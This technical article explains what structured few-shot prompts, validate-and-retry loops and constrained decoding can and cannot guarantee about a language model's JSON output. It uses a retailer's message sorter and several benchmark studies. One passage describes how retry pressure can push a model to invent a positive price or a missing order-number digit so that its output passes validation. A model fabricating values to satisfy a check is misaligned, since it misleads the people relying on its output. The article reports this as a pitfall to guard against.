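# Few-shot prompts with structured context: what they can and cannot guarantee about a language model's output

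## What is a structured few-shot prompt, and what would a guarantee about it mean?

A structured few-shot prompt is text that a person or program gives to a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The prompt separates a task into instructions, background, a few worked examples, a description of the required answer format, and the input itself. Companies use such prompts for bulk clerical work, such as turning invoices into database rows or sorting customers' messages. The software that receives the answers needs them all in the same format, and people who write these prompts often call the results reliable. Reliability here means how consistently the outputs are correct over repeated runs and varied inputs.

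### How a prompt acts on the output

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word. For any sequence of tokens it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate step, decoding, picks one token. The program appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives the formula as

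```
P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / (sum over all tokens u of exp(z_u / T))
```

where z_v is the score of token v and T is a setting, the temperature. As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes almost all the probability and decoding picks it every time. A higher T spreads the probability out, and the same prompt can then yield different text on two runs.

The exponential of a number is never zero, so the formula gives every wrong token some probability, however strongly the prompt favours the right one. Common decoding settings discard the least probable tokens, but a wrong token can be probable enough to be kept. The chance of at least one error also grows with the length of the output. If each of 60 tokens had an independent 99.9% chance of being acceptable, the whole output would be acceptable about 94% of the time.

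Setting T to zero removes most of the variation between runs, but the model will still choose a wrong token if that token scores highest. Verma (2026) reports in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that some recent models (the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8) reject the setting and run at their providers' defaults.

The prompt is the beginning of the sequence that the model continues. It changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow but not the model's weights, which were fixed in training. Researchers call adapting to a task from the prompt alone in-context learning. Constrained decoding instead acts when each token is picked, blocking any token that would break a required format.

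Much of the vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). At the time, people usually adapted a model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Each example paired an input with its desired output. They called a prompt few-shot if it had as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, one-shot if it had one, and zero-shot if it had only an instruction. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On many other tests, few-shot GPT-3 did worse than fine-tuned models. The paper also left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

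### The parts of a prompt

Suppose a furniture retailer wants each customer message as a JSON object, JSON being a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. The object needs a category, an order number in the company's fixed pattern, and a summary of at most 200 characters. One message in 200 reports an injury. A complete prompt for the job could be this:

```
ROLE
You sort messages for a furniture retailer's service desk.

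CONTEXT
The injury team replies within an hour. Other teams reply
within two days.

RULES
1. Choose one category: billing, delivery, injury or other.
2. If anyone was hurt, choose injury, whatever else the
   message is about.
3. Copy the order number. If there is none, write null.
4. Summarise the message in at most 200 characters.
5. Return only a JSON object that fits the schema.

SCHEMA
{"type": "object",
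 "properties": {
   "category": {"enum": ["billing", "delivery", "injury", "other"]},
   "order_number": {"type": ["string", "null"],
                    "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}-[0-9]{6}$"},
   "summary": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 200}},
 "required": ["category", "order_number", "summary"],
 "additionalProperties": false}

EXAMPLES
Message: I paid twice for order KL-204518.
Output: {"category": "billing", "order_number": "KL-204518",
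         "summary": "Customer paid twice for one order."}

Message: My desk was due on Monday. Where is it? RT-771902
Output: {"category": "delivery", "order_number": "RT-771902",
         "summary": "Desk due Monday has not arrived."}

Message: The chair from BN-330467 collapsed and I cut my hand.
Output: {"category": "injury", "order_number": "BN-330467",
         "summary": "Chair collapsed; customer cut a hand."}

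Message: Do you sell spare cushions?
Output: {"category": "other", "order_number": null,
         "summary": "Customer asks about spare cushions."}

MESSAGE TO SORT
[the new message goes here]
```

The role line sets the general manner of the answers, and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that even a single sentence of this kind makes a difference. The context supplies facts that the model could not otherwise have, in this case why a misfiled injury matters. Anthropic recommends giving such reasons because, it says, its models generalise from explanations. The rules state what to do, including when two categories fit. The schema describes the required fields, their types and their limits in JSON Schema, a notation that ordinary code can also read. The retailer can therefore use the same schema in a validator, a program that checks each finished output against it.

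The examples show how to map a message to an object. Anthropic recommends that they resemble real inputs, cover unusual ones, and be clearly separated from the instructions. This prompt has one example for each category, so a quarter of the examples are injury reports. Injury reports are rare, however, with a base rate (share of real inputs) of half a percent.

Advice on the order of the parts differs. OpenAI's *prompt engineering* guide, whose samples use GPT-6 Astra, suggests identity, instructions, examples and then context, which it usually places near the end. For prompts with 20,000 or more tokens of documents, Anthropic advises putting the documents first, above the instructions. Neither company treats its ordering as settled. OpenAI warns that even two snapshots of one model family can respond differently to the same prompt, and recommends fixing the snapshot and building tests. Anthropic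 asks developers to re-check any technique on their own model if it was measured on a different one.

### Named frameworks

Many people write prompts using a prompt framework, a reusable recipe for the parts. CO-STAR, a well-known one, stands for context, objective, style, tone, audience and response. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, teaches it to public officers, and GovTech's *Mastering the art of prompt engineering with Empower* (2025) illustrates it with a request for a mailing about climate change that has a clause for each letter. RISEN stands for role, instructions, steps, end goal and narrowing. 5W3H has eight headings, from what, why and who to how much and how it should feel. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026) adds ICIO and CRISPE to the list and calls all such recipes informal.

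It is fair to call RISEN informal. In *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, Peng (2026) found no academic publication behind it, and a chart in the paper expands its last two letters differently, as "expected output" and "nuances".

These frameworks are checklists for the writer. The model receives the finished text, and nothing in the model checks that a heading is present or that the output follows the instructions under it. A checklist can still help by reminding the writer to include something they would otherwise leave out. Peng, who works for the company behind 5W3H, compared the three frameworks with plain one-sentence requests on 60 writing tasks in three languages, using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored from 1 to 5 how well each output met the user's likely intent. Structured prompts raised Gemini's average by about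 one point and Claude's by 0.2. The three frameworks scored almost the same, with 4.930 for 5W3H, 4.978 for CO-STAR and 4.983 for RISEN.

The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have separated the three recipes. The tasks, such as writing a Tokyo travel guide, also had no single right answer. The result supports spelling out a request, especially for a weaker model, but has little bearing on whether a sorter recognises an injury. None of the recipes has a heading for worked examples.

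### Four levels of success

A customer might write to the furniture retailer, "The shelf from KL-204518 fell and bruised my arm. Also, where is my refund?" An answer to this message can succeed or fail at four levels.

| What has to hold | An output that fails at this point | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The output parses as JSON | The object, with "Here is your result:" in front of it | A JSON parser |
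| It fits the schema | Category "injury and billing" | A validator |
| Its values are right | Category "billing" | Someone who has read the message |
| The right rule produced them | "injury", but because a shelf broke, when the rule asks whether a person was hurt | Further messages that vary one detail at a time |

An output is valid if it parses and fits the schema, and correct if its values are also right for the input. According to OpenAI's *structured outputs* guide, the company's older JSON mode ensures only that the output parses, while the newer Structured Outputs feature ensures that it also fits the schema, except when the model refuses or the reply hits a length limit.

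Being faithful to the source can conflict with fitting the schema. Verma asked for identifiers that begin with a letter, but a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue` for an entity whose name was that street address. The retailer will have the same problem when a customer types "KL 204518" with a space, because rule 3 requires copying the number and the schema requires a hyphen.

A model can return valid output far more often than correct output. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each returned field with a checked answer. The texts were encyclopedia passages and transcripts of scanned documents and meetings. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, matched the schema on 99.3% of records but returned a wholly correct object on 46.9%. The best score for individual values was 83.0% on the encyclopedia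 passages, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings. One model listed someone's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", an error that schema validation would not catch.

Some of that gap comes from strict marking. "United States" scores nothing where the answer key has "American", and right values in the wrong order also score nothing. One sample schema includes a free-text field for reasoning, which two careful people would word differently. Singh and colleagues also switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. GPT-5.4 scores 86.9% on their softer measure, which gives credit for overlapping words, but that is still well short of 99.3%. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test on PDF documents with longer schemas, found a wider gap in one domain, where 90% of outputs were valid and 12.5% passed.

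The fourth level is the hardest to observe, because a model can give the right output on every tested message while following the wrong rule. For example, a sorter might assign "injury" based on mentions of breakage and blood. It would correctly sort test messages about a collapsed chair and a fallen shelf. But if a customer wrote that her daughter had had a rash since the new mattress came, it would sort the message as "other" instead of "injury".

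*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and cite the parts they relied on, so that agreement on labels could be measured separately from agreement on rules. Models that gave the same label mostly cited similar rules, and their citations diverged when their labels did. However, the model generates the citation too, so it may not reflect what produced the label. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) examined the errors of a system trained to detect which legal rules French courts had applied without naming them. Of its 66 false alarms, 37 came from passages that contained a statute's language although the court had not applied the statute, and in 28 the system identified the right area of law but the wrong rule. The human annotators had disagreed on 45 of the 66, so in many of these cases the right rule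 was in dispute.

### Guarantee, rate and tendency

A guarantee holds for every input and every run because something in the system rules out any other outcome. A few lines of code can provide one. If a validator checks the model's output before it reaches the retailer's database, and rejects every object whose category is not one of the four names, then no fifth category reaches the database, whatever the customer typed and whichever model wrote the answer. The validator does not guarantee that any object will reach the database, since a model could fail on every retry.

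A measured rate, such as the 99.3% for GPT-5.4, holds for the inputs tested, with the model, prompt and settings of that test. It applies to new inputs only to the extent that they resemble the tested ones. A rate over all inputs can also hide failures on one class of input. A sorter that filed every injury report under "other" and got everything else right would score 99.5% on category.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of work on language models that take actions, recommends writing safety properties as probabilities, because the same prompt can lead to different actions on different runs. One example is that the chance of accessing data without prior authentication stays below 0.01. The retailer's version would be that an injury report has less than a 1% chance of being put in another category, which a test on injury reports could refute. Only one of the studies the survey covers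 took a probabilistic approach.

A tendency is an effect whose direction is known but whose size is not. Anthropic's remark that a few well-made examples improve accuracy and consistency describes a tendency, which is useful to someone drafting a prompt. Every rule in the retailer's prompt, including rule 5, also creates only a tendency, however firmly the writer words it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls policies that exist only as prompt text "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against relying on them wherever a hard mechanism is available. *Grounded Inference* (2026) holds that prompting can make valid results more likely but cannot guarantee them, and recommends using models only for work that fixed rules cannot do.

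By that standard, code should take over much of the retailer's prompt. It can check every output against the category list, the 200-character limit and the order-number pattern, and a simple text search could extract most order numbers without a model. But no pattern matches every way a customer might describe an injury. For messages like the ones about the rash and the mattress, the retailer can at most measure how often the model handles them correctly, and only if its tests include injury reports of that kind.

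## How reliably do models follow a schema that is only written in the prompt?

A schema written only in the prompt can't prevent a model from generating a reply that breaks it. In a test of nine models in August 2026, the share of replies that broke the schema ranged from 3.5% to 66.1%. Programs that depend on the format therefore check each reply and ask again when the check fails.

### Validate and retry

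Many Python programs check a model's output with Pydantic, a library that tests data against the fields, types and limits a programmer has declared for a record.

1. The program converts the declaration into a JSON Schema and puts it in the prompt, with an instruction to return only JSON.
2. The model generates a reply.
3. The program parses the reply and validates it. A reply that passes goes on to the rest of the software.
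4. If the reply fails, the program adds it to the conversation together with the error message and asks the model to try again.
5. After a set number of retries, the program gives up and raises an error.

Pydantic AI, a framework for building AI agents, has three output modes, one of which puts the schema in the prompt. This mode works with every model, but the documentation calls it "often the least reliable approach" because nothing forces the model to match the schema during generation. A program also needs to validate the output to check rules that JSON Schema cannot express, such as a rule that a count must equal the length of a list.

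The loop pushes the model towards output that is valid but not necessarily correct. *Retry Mechanisms*, the guide to another library that runs this loop, Instructor, gives an example in which the input lists a pen's price as -5 and the schema requires a price above zero. When validation fails, the library prompts the model to fix the price. The model will fail every retry if it copies the price faithfully, but it can pass by making up a positive one. The furniture retailer would have the same problem with a customer who leaves a digit out of an order number, because the validator would accept either null or a number with an invented digit.

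### What nine models got wrong

Verma ran this pipeline with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each run took one question through three steps, each with its own schema. The model first listed the people, places and organisations in the question and gave each an identifier, then wrote facts about them with a note on coverage, and finally answered the question. The questions came from HotpotQA, where an answer needs facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and from FinanceBench, which covers company finances. The schemas limited facts and answers to 400 characters and coverage notes to 250. Identifiers had to be 3 to 31 characters long and start with a lower-case letter.

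The prompt contained the schema and told the model to return only the JSON, without code fences (the lines of three backticks that mark the start and end of a block of code). A strict JSON parser rejects the whole reply if the JSON is wrapped in them. Each step allowed up to three retries, and Verma counted every generated reply as an attempt. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28.2%) failed.

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure | Runs completed |
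|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence | 142 of 166 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence | 82 of 82 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | The schema itself in place of an answer | 70 of 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Text over a length cap | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier that breaks the pattern | 69 of 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier that breaks the pattern | 84 of 84 |
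| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Text over a length cap | 84 of 84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier that breaks the pattern | 85 of 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier that breaks the pattern | 82 of 82 |

Including 200 further runs on looser versions of the schema, 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. Of the 1,126 failures, 681 were code fences, 263 were text over a length cap, 126 were identifiers that broke the pattern, and 38 were replies that repeated the schema. The other 18 had prose before the JSON, a value outside a fixed list, or no JSON that would parse.

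Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the failures. Without it, the overall failure rate falls from 28.2% to 9.3%, so the overall rate mostly reflects one model's failures. GPT-4o mini, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o failed at similar rates but for different reasons, so a developer who switched from one to another would have a new problem to fix. A newer model is not always safer. Sonnet 4.6 never used a code fence in 502 attempts, while Sonnet 5 used one in 41 of 313.

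The schema and the input matter as much as the model. Singh and colleagues also put the schema in the prompt, but their sample schemas fix only field names, types and nesting, with no length caps or patterns. On encyclopedia passages, the median of their 21 models followed the schema 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 followed it 99.97% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest, 85.8%. On meeting transcripts, which were about eight times as long, GPT-5.4 fell to 86.9% and GPT-OSS-20B to 53.9%.

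In the worst case, a prompt may not produce the format at all. *Lot Machine* (2026), a project that extracts lots from auction catalogues, reports that small models compressed to fit on local computers never produced valid JSON from the prompt alone, although the larger hosted models did reasonably well.

### Why some retries never succeed

All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts came back in a code fence, although the prompt forbade fences. On the second attempt, 240 passed and 165 still had a fence, and no later attempt had one. After retries, 451 of the 475 steps had produced a valid reply. The other 24 ran out of retries, and in each case the last attempt still had a field that was too long.

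Verma stripped the code fences from the 681 fenced replies and validated the rest of each reply. Only 327 (48.0%) passed. Of the other 354, all but 27 broke a length cap. The original error messages for these replies showed only a JSON parsing error, because the parser had stopped at the backticks and the validator had never measured the fields.

In 23 of the 24 failed steps, events went the same way:

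| Attempt | Code fence? | Field too long? | Error message sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Invalid JSON |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Invalid JSON |
| 3 | No | Yes | Over the length cap |
| 4 | No | Yes | None, as no retries were left |

The same field exceeded its length cap on all four attempts, but only one of the three retry messages mentioned the length. Across all nine models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages mentioned only a parsing error when the reply also broke the schema.

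Verma proposes stripping the fence in code, validating the contents, and putting any remaining error in the retry message. Stripping the fence alone would have made 327 failed replies valid, and it requires no prompt. Verma did not test whether the better message would fix the 24 steps. It may not, because the schema in the prompt had included the cap from the start.

Length is also hard for a model to control. It has no built-in count of characters, so it must estimate how long a sentence will be before finishing it. *LIFEBench* (2025) measured how well 26 models kept to a requested length. When asked for an exact length, 23 of them scored below 60, and the best, o3-mini, scored 75.4. Those models are now old, and an exact length is harder to hit than a maximum, but a maximum poses the same kind of difficulty.

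Sometimes the simplest fix is to change the schema. Sonnet 4.6's coverage notes that broke the 250-character cap had between 251 and 315 characters. Verma raised the three caps and revalidated the same stored replies. All 18 length failures passed, and the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. If the retailer chose 200 characters for its summaries only because it was a round number, it should check how long the summaries are before setting a cap. If the limit is real, code can cut the summary at 200 characters, though it may lose the end of a sentence.

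A validator's error message can also suggest the wrong fix. Verma's identifier pattern included a length limit, so the validator reported a 35-character identifier as a pattern error. After Verma loosened the pattern to allow more kinds of character, identifiers from the two GPT-5.6 models tested no longer failed for beginning with a digit, but some were still too long.

#### Does the error message help?

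Every retry in Verma's test included the error message, so the test doesn't show how much of any improvement came from the message and how much from trying again. The right comparison is with a plain retry, in which the program resends only the original prompt.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Yuvraj Verma, 2026) compared plain retries with retries in which the model saw its failed program and the test results. It tested small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 short programming problems, with up to eight retries each. The model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the problems with plain retries and 68.8% with feedback. With 3 billion the figures were 77.8% and 73.5%, and with 7 billion they were 82.0% and 81.0%, a statistical tie. Models that saw their failed program produced it again almost unchanged in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of plain retries. Verma calls this anchoring.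 It lowered the solve rate less for models whose first attempts were better, so it may have little effect on a large model.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) reports something similar from interactive search tasks. When a model made an invalid query, retrying silently worked better than showing it the error, because models that saw the error often repeated the query. *Seq@K* (2026), which tests how models revise their work after feedback, includes a case from a larger model, GPT-5.2, which was supposed to decline an off-topic question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. The model's revisions changed other parts of the answer, and it failed the same criterion on all five attempts.

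Two studies, however, found that agents succeeded more often when error messages gave more information. In a text adventure game, *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found that messages giving the failed command and the valid alternatives raised the success rate over raw error output by 44 points for a Qwen model and 42 for a Llama model. Plain sentences with the same information did just as well as structured fields. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) tested agents that call other software, with 30 trials for each model and type of message. Explaining the error in plain English raised success by 30 to 50 points over a generic error.

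These results are compatible if error messages help mainly when they give the model new information. The list of valid commands in the game was new. A message that a field may have at most 250 characters repeats a limit from the prompt and adds only that the last reply exceeded it. But in one run of Verma's test, GPT-4o mini's last three attempts all broke a rule that the prompt had left out by mistake, even though the error messages gave the required pattern.

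A developer can easily try both kinds of retry, but a plain retry needs a temperature above zero. Otherwise, the model will usually give the same wrong reply.

### What a better prompt changed

Verma also tried two other prompts on Haiku 4.5, using HotpotQA questions. The aggressive prompt had demands in capitals and a warning that the program would reject any reply that began with backticks. The few-shot prompt kept the baseline instructions and added a made-up object with two placeholder fields, shown once bare and marked as correct, and once in a code fence and marked as incorrect. It did not include a question paired with the right output, and neither version of the object contained anything about length.

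| | Baseline | Aggressive | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,066 | 189 | 176 |
| Failed for any reason | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| In a code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Reported as too long | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Too long, counting replies in fences | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

About as many replies were too long under either prompt, as the last row shows. Reported length failures still rose from 14.4% to 22.7% with the few-shot prompt (fourth row), because fewer replies had fences that kept the validator from detecting excess length. The example reduced fencing but had little effect on anything it did not illustrate.

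The test cannot show which of the three prompts is best. The baseline had 134 runs over 50 questions, while the other prompts had 30 runs each, all collected after the last baseline batch. Verma did not match the questions across prompts. If the few-shot prompt happened to get questions with shorter answers, its replies would have exceeded fewer caps regardless of what the prompt contained. The gap between 52.4% and 50.0% amounts to about four replies. Counting attempts also combines how often a first reply fails with how many more replies a repeated failure adds. A fair comparison would put the same questions to every prompt, alternate between the prompts, and report first attempts separately.

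The fall in code fences is probably still real. Under the baseline prompt, every first attempt had a fence, on every question and in every batch. The few-shot prompt produced 44 fenced replies, and its 30 runs must have included at least 89 first attempts, so at least half of those attempts had no fence. A different choice of questions could hardly explain that. But code can strip a fence every time, so having fewer fences makes little difference to a program that already strips them.

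### Where should definitions go?

A schema can also contain instructions. Each field in a JSON Schema may have a free-text description, which the model receives along with the field's name and type. The retailer could therefore explain what counts as an injury in the prompt's rules, in the description of the category field, or in both.

*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) tested models on a task they could not solve from the category names. They had to sort 48 short workplace messages, 12 in each of four categories. One category was for messages that state a conclusion and then a reason, such as "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." The labels were invented words: tomil, varek, selmo and drava. A model given only the labels should get about 25% right by guessing, and most did. GPT-4.1 got 45.8% because it guessed only two of the labels and they happened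 to fit.

Lin then gave the models identical definitions in different places. One was the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer sends ahead of the user's message. Another was the schema description. The providers' structured-output features handled the format in every case, so the scores reflect only the choice of label. Each model went through the 48 messages five times. These are the average accuracies with the models' built-in reasoning switched off:

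| Model | Definitions in schema | Definitions in system prompt | Right in system prompt, wrong in schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8% | 52.5% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9% | 83.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 11 to 13 points higher with the definitions in the system prompt. The other four models did about equally well with either placement. The wording around the definitions also affected some models. GPT-5.4 dropped from 91.3% to 78.8% when Lin kept the definitions in the system prompt but wrote them as a block of JSON.

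The last column comes from a conflict test. The system prompt had the right definitions, while the schema gave each category another category's definition. A model that ignored the schema would score the same as before, one that guessed would score 25%, and one that always followed the schema would score zero. Haiku 4.5 scored 7.1%, so it was mostly following the wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 had scored 100% with the definitions in either place, but it got more than a quarter of its answers wrong in the conflict test. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 largely ignored the schema's definitions.

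Each of the 48 messages counts for about two percentage points, so the gap between the two placements for GPT-4.1 is six messages. The five repeats measure how much the answers vary on those same messages, and a different set of 48 could have given a smaller gap. The conflict results are much less fragile, since Haiku 4.5 lost about 22 messages and GPT-5.5 about 13. Lin also tested tasks with several fields and found no reliable effect of placement. The retailer's schema has three fields, so the retailer has little reason to expect a gain from moving its definitions.

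The retailer has more reason to worry about conflicts, because they can arise by accident. By default, Pydantic takes a description from the docstring, the explanatory comment that a programmer writes inside the declaration. Suppose a programmer at the retailer writes there that an injury means a broken product hurt the customer, while the retailer's rule says to choose "injury" if anyone was hurt. A child's rash from a new mattress fits the rule but not the comment, and a model could follow either. Lin's test used the most extreme conflict possible, with every definition wrong, so a small discrepancy like this one would presumably do less damage overall, and the damage would occur in the unusual cases where the two texts disagree. Lin recommends keeping each definition in one place, by default the system prompt.

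### A reasoning field before the label

The largest gain in Lin's experiments came from requiring the model to fill in a free-text reasoning field before the label, with the definitions left in the schema. All five configurations that had room to improve did so, by 15 to 24 points. GPT-4.1 rose from 77.1% to 97.9%, GPT-5.4 from 80.0% to 100%, and Haiku 4.5 from 53.8% to 77.5%. Sonnet 4.6 rose from 82.9% to 97.5%, and it still gained 17.5 points with its built-in reasoning set to medium.

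The order of the fields matters because a model generates the object from top to bottom, so an explanation can affect the label only if its field comes first. Lin did not test the reasoning field together with the definitions in the system prompt, so it is unclear whether combining them would improve results more than either does alone.

Other experiments support the idea, with exceptions. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that JSON output improved the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast on logic puzzles. When the models chose their own format, they tended to start with a table and fill it in before working through the clues. The JSON format included a field where they could reason first.

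The name of a field can matter as well. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gave seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, school mathematics problems to answer in JSON. Le changed only the name of the reasoning field, from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. When only the enforced schema used the long name, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 81.3% to 89.1%, but Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 60.5% to 48.5%. When the prompt's copy of the schema used the long name too, the Llama model scored 68.5%.

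A reasoning field above "category" is worth testing on the retailer's real messages, including injury reports. The field should not have a tight length cap, because any cap on free text adds a way for a reply to fail. The retailer's software can discard the reasoning once it has stored the label, or keep it for staff who review doubtful cases.

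## What does enforcing a schema during generation guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema, so a reply that isn't cut off always has the required format. Code fences, the most common failure in Verma's test, cannot occur. The values can still be wrong, and sometimes the schema itself forces a wrong value.

### How the mask works

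Once the model has scored every token, a program gives a probability of zero to each token that could not lead to valid output. Some tools did this before 2023, but they checked the whole vocabulary, often tens of thousands of tokens, at every step. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, replaced that check with a lookup, and today's engines go back to their method:

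1. The program compiles the schema into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as it reads characters.
2. For each state, it works out in advance which tokens are allowed and stores the list.
3. During generation, the model scores all tokens as usual.
4. The program looks up the list for the current state and masks every other token, which sets its probability to zero.
5. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and decoding picks a token.
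6. The automaton reads that token and moves to a new state. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the output is complete.

The retailer's order numbers consist of two capital letters, a hyphen and six digits. An automaton for this pattern needs ten states, one for each number of characters read, from zero to nine.

| State | Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | a capital letter |
| 1 | `K` | a capital letter |
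| 2 | `KL` | a hyphen |
| 3 | `KL-` | a digit |
| 4 to 8 | `KL-2` to `KL-20451` | a digit |
| 9 | `KL-204518` | the closing quotation mark |

State 9 is the accepting state, where the pattern is complete. Any character that the table does not allow leads to a dead state, from which nothing can complete the pattern. All other states are live. In *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025), the mask allows a token if reading all its characters from the current state ends in a live state. One token can therefore cross several states. For example, `-20` moves the automaton from state 2 to state 5.

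Suppose a customer types "KL 204518", with a space, and the model has generated `KL` so far. The probabilities before masking are invented for this example.

| Next token | Leads to | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a space | dead state | 70% | 0% |
| `-` | state 3 | 15% | 75% |
| `204` | dead state | 8% | 0% |
| `-20` | state 5 | 5% | 25% |
| `"` | dead state | 2% | 0% |

The two allowed tokens had 20% of the probability between them, so the program divides each by 0.2. In general, for an allowed token v:

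```
P_masked(v) = P(v) / (sum over allowed tokens u of P(u))
```

For any other token, P_masked is zero. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in practice, engines set the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity before converting scores to probabilities. The exponential of that score is exactly zero, which no finite score can produce.

The mask therefore makes the order number fit the schema instead of copying it exactly as the customer wrote it. The output will have the hyphen that the retailer's database needs, even though the model gave the space a much higher probability.

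### The engines in use

A fixed set of states can match a pattern like the order number, but it can't count how many JSON objects are still open, because they can be nested to any depth. Willard and Louf therefore extended their method to grammars by adding a memory of what is open. A token such as `}}` is then allowed only if at least two objects are open.

Their library, Outlines, is still in use. Another main engine, XGrammar, sorts the tokens for each state into always allowed, never allowed and context-dependent, so it has to check only the last group during generation. Its successor, XGrammar-2, is for AI agents, whose requests can each include dozens or hundreds of tools. It lets the model write freely until a tag opens a tool call, enforces that tool's schema, and then returns to free text. Li and colleagues have built it into vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running open models.

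Enforcing a schema can add little time to generation. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two engines on five small models. XGrammar compiled each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average, and 19.5 seconds at worst, and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%.

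Customers of a commercial provider send a schema with the request, and the provider chooses the engine that compiles it. According to Anthropic's guide to structured outputs, the first request with a new schema takes longer, and Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Anthropic also automatically adds a description of the required format to the prompt.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

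OpenAI tells developers they have no need to "validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses". Anthropic promises replies that always parse, have the right types and need no retries for schema violations. In its guide to structured outputs, Google promises JSON with correct syntax but advises developers to "always validate values" in their own application.

These promises hold only if the automaton contains every rule in the schema and generation follows it to an accepting state. Most of the exceptions in the companies' documentation are cases where one of these conditions fails.

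#### Rules the provider does not enforce

Each company supports only part of JSON Schema. For the retailer's schema, their documentation from the second half of 2026 gives this picture:

| Rule in the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category is one of four names | Supported | Supported, except for capitalisation | Supported |
| Order number fits the pattern | Supported | Supported for simple patterns | Not listed |
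| Order number may be null | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Summary has at most 200 characters | Not listed | Rejected with an error | Not listed |
| No extra fields | Supported | Supported | Supported |

The retailer should therefore check the length of the summary itself and, if it uses Google, the order number too. More than half of the failed replies in Verma's test had text over a cap, which a provider that cannot enforce caps would not have prevented. Some of Anthropic's programming libraries can adapt a schema with unsupported limits and then validate the reply, but the retailer would again have to handle failures.

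An engine could enforce a 200-character cap, since counting the characters takes only 201 states. But the mask would allow any text up to the 200th character and then only the closing quotation mark, so the summary could stop in the middle of a word, as it could if ordinary code truncated it.

Capitalisation is an exception, because a mask could in principle enforce it. Anthropic warns that a model may return "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", with no error or warning. The difference is usually in the first letter after a space, so the retailer's one-word categories are at little risk. Its software should still ignore capitalisation when comparing categories.

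Providers also limit the size of a schema. OpenAI accepts up to 5,000 properties and ten levels of nesting, and requires every field to be present, although a field's value may be null. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields with a choice of types, such as the order number, which is text or null. It also rejects any schema whose grammar grows too large or takes more than 180 seconds to compile. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. Google warns that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas but gives no numbers.

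The schema features that providers support change over time. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for alternatives within a schema, schemas that refer to themselves, and numerical limits. Anthropic does not support self-referring schemas or numerical limits, so a schema that works with one provider may fail with another.

#### Refusals and cut-off replies

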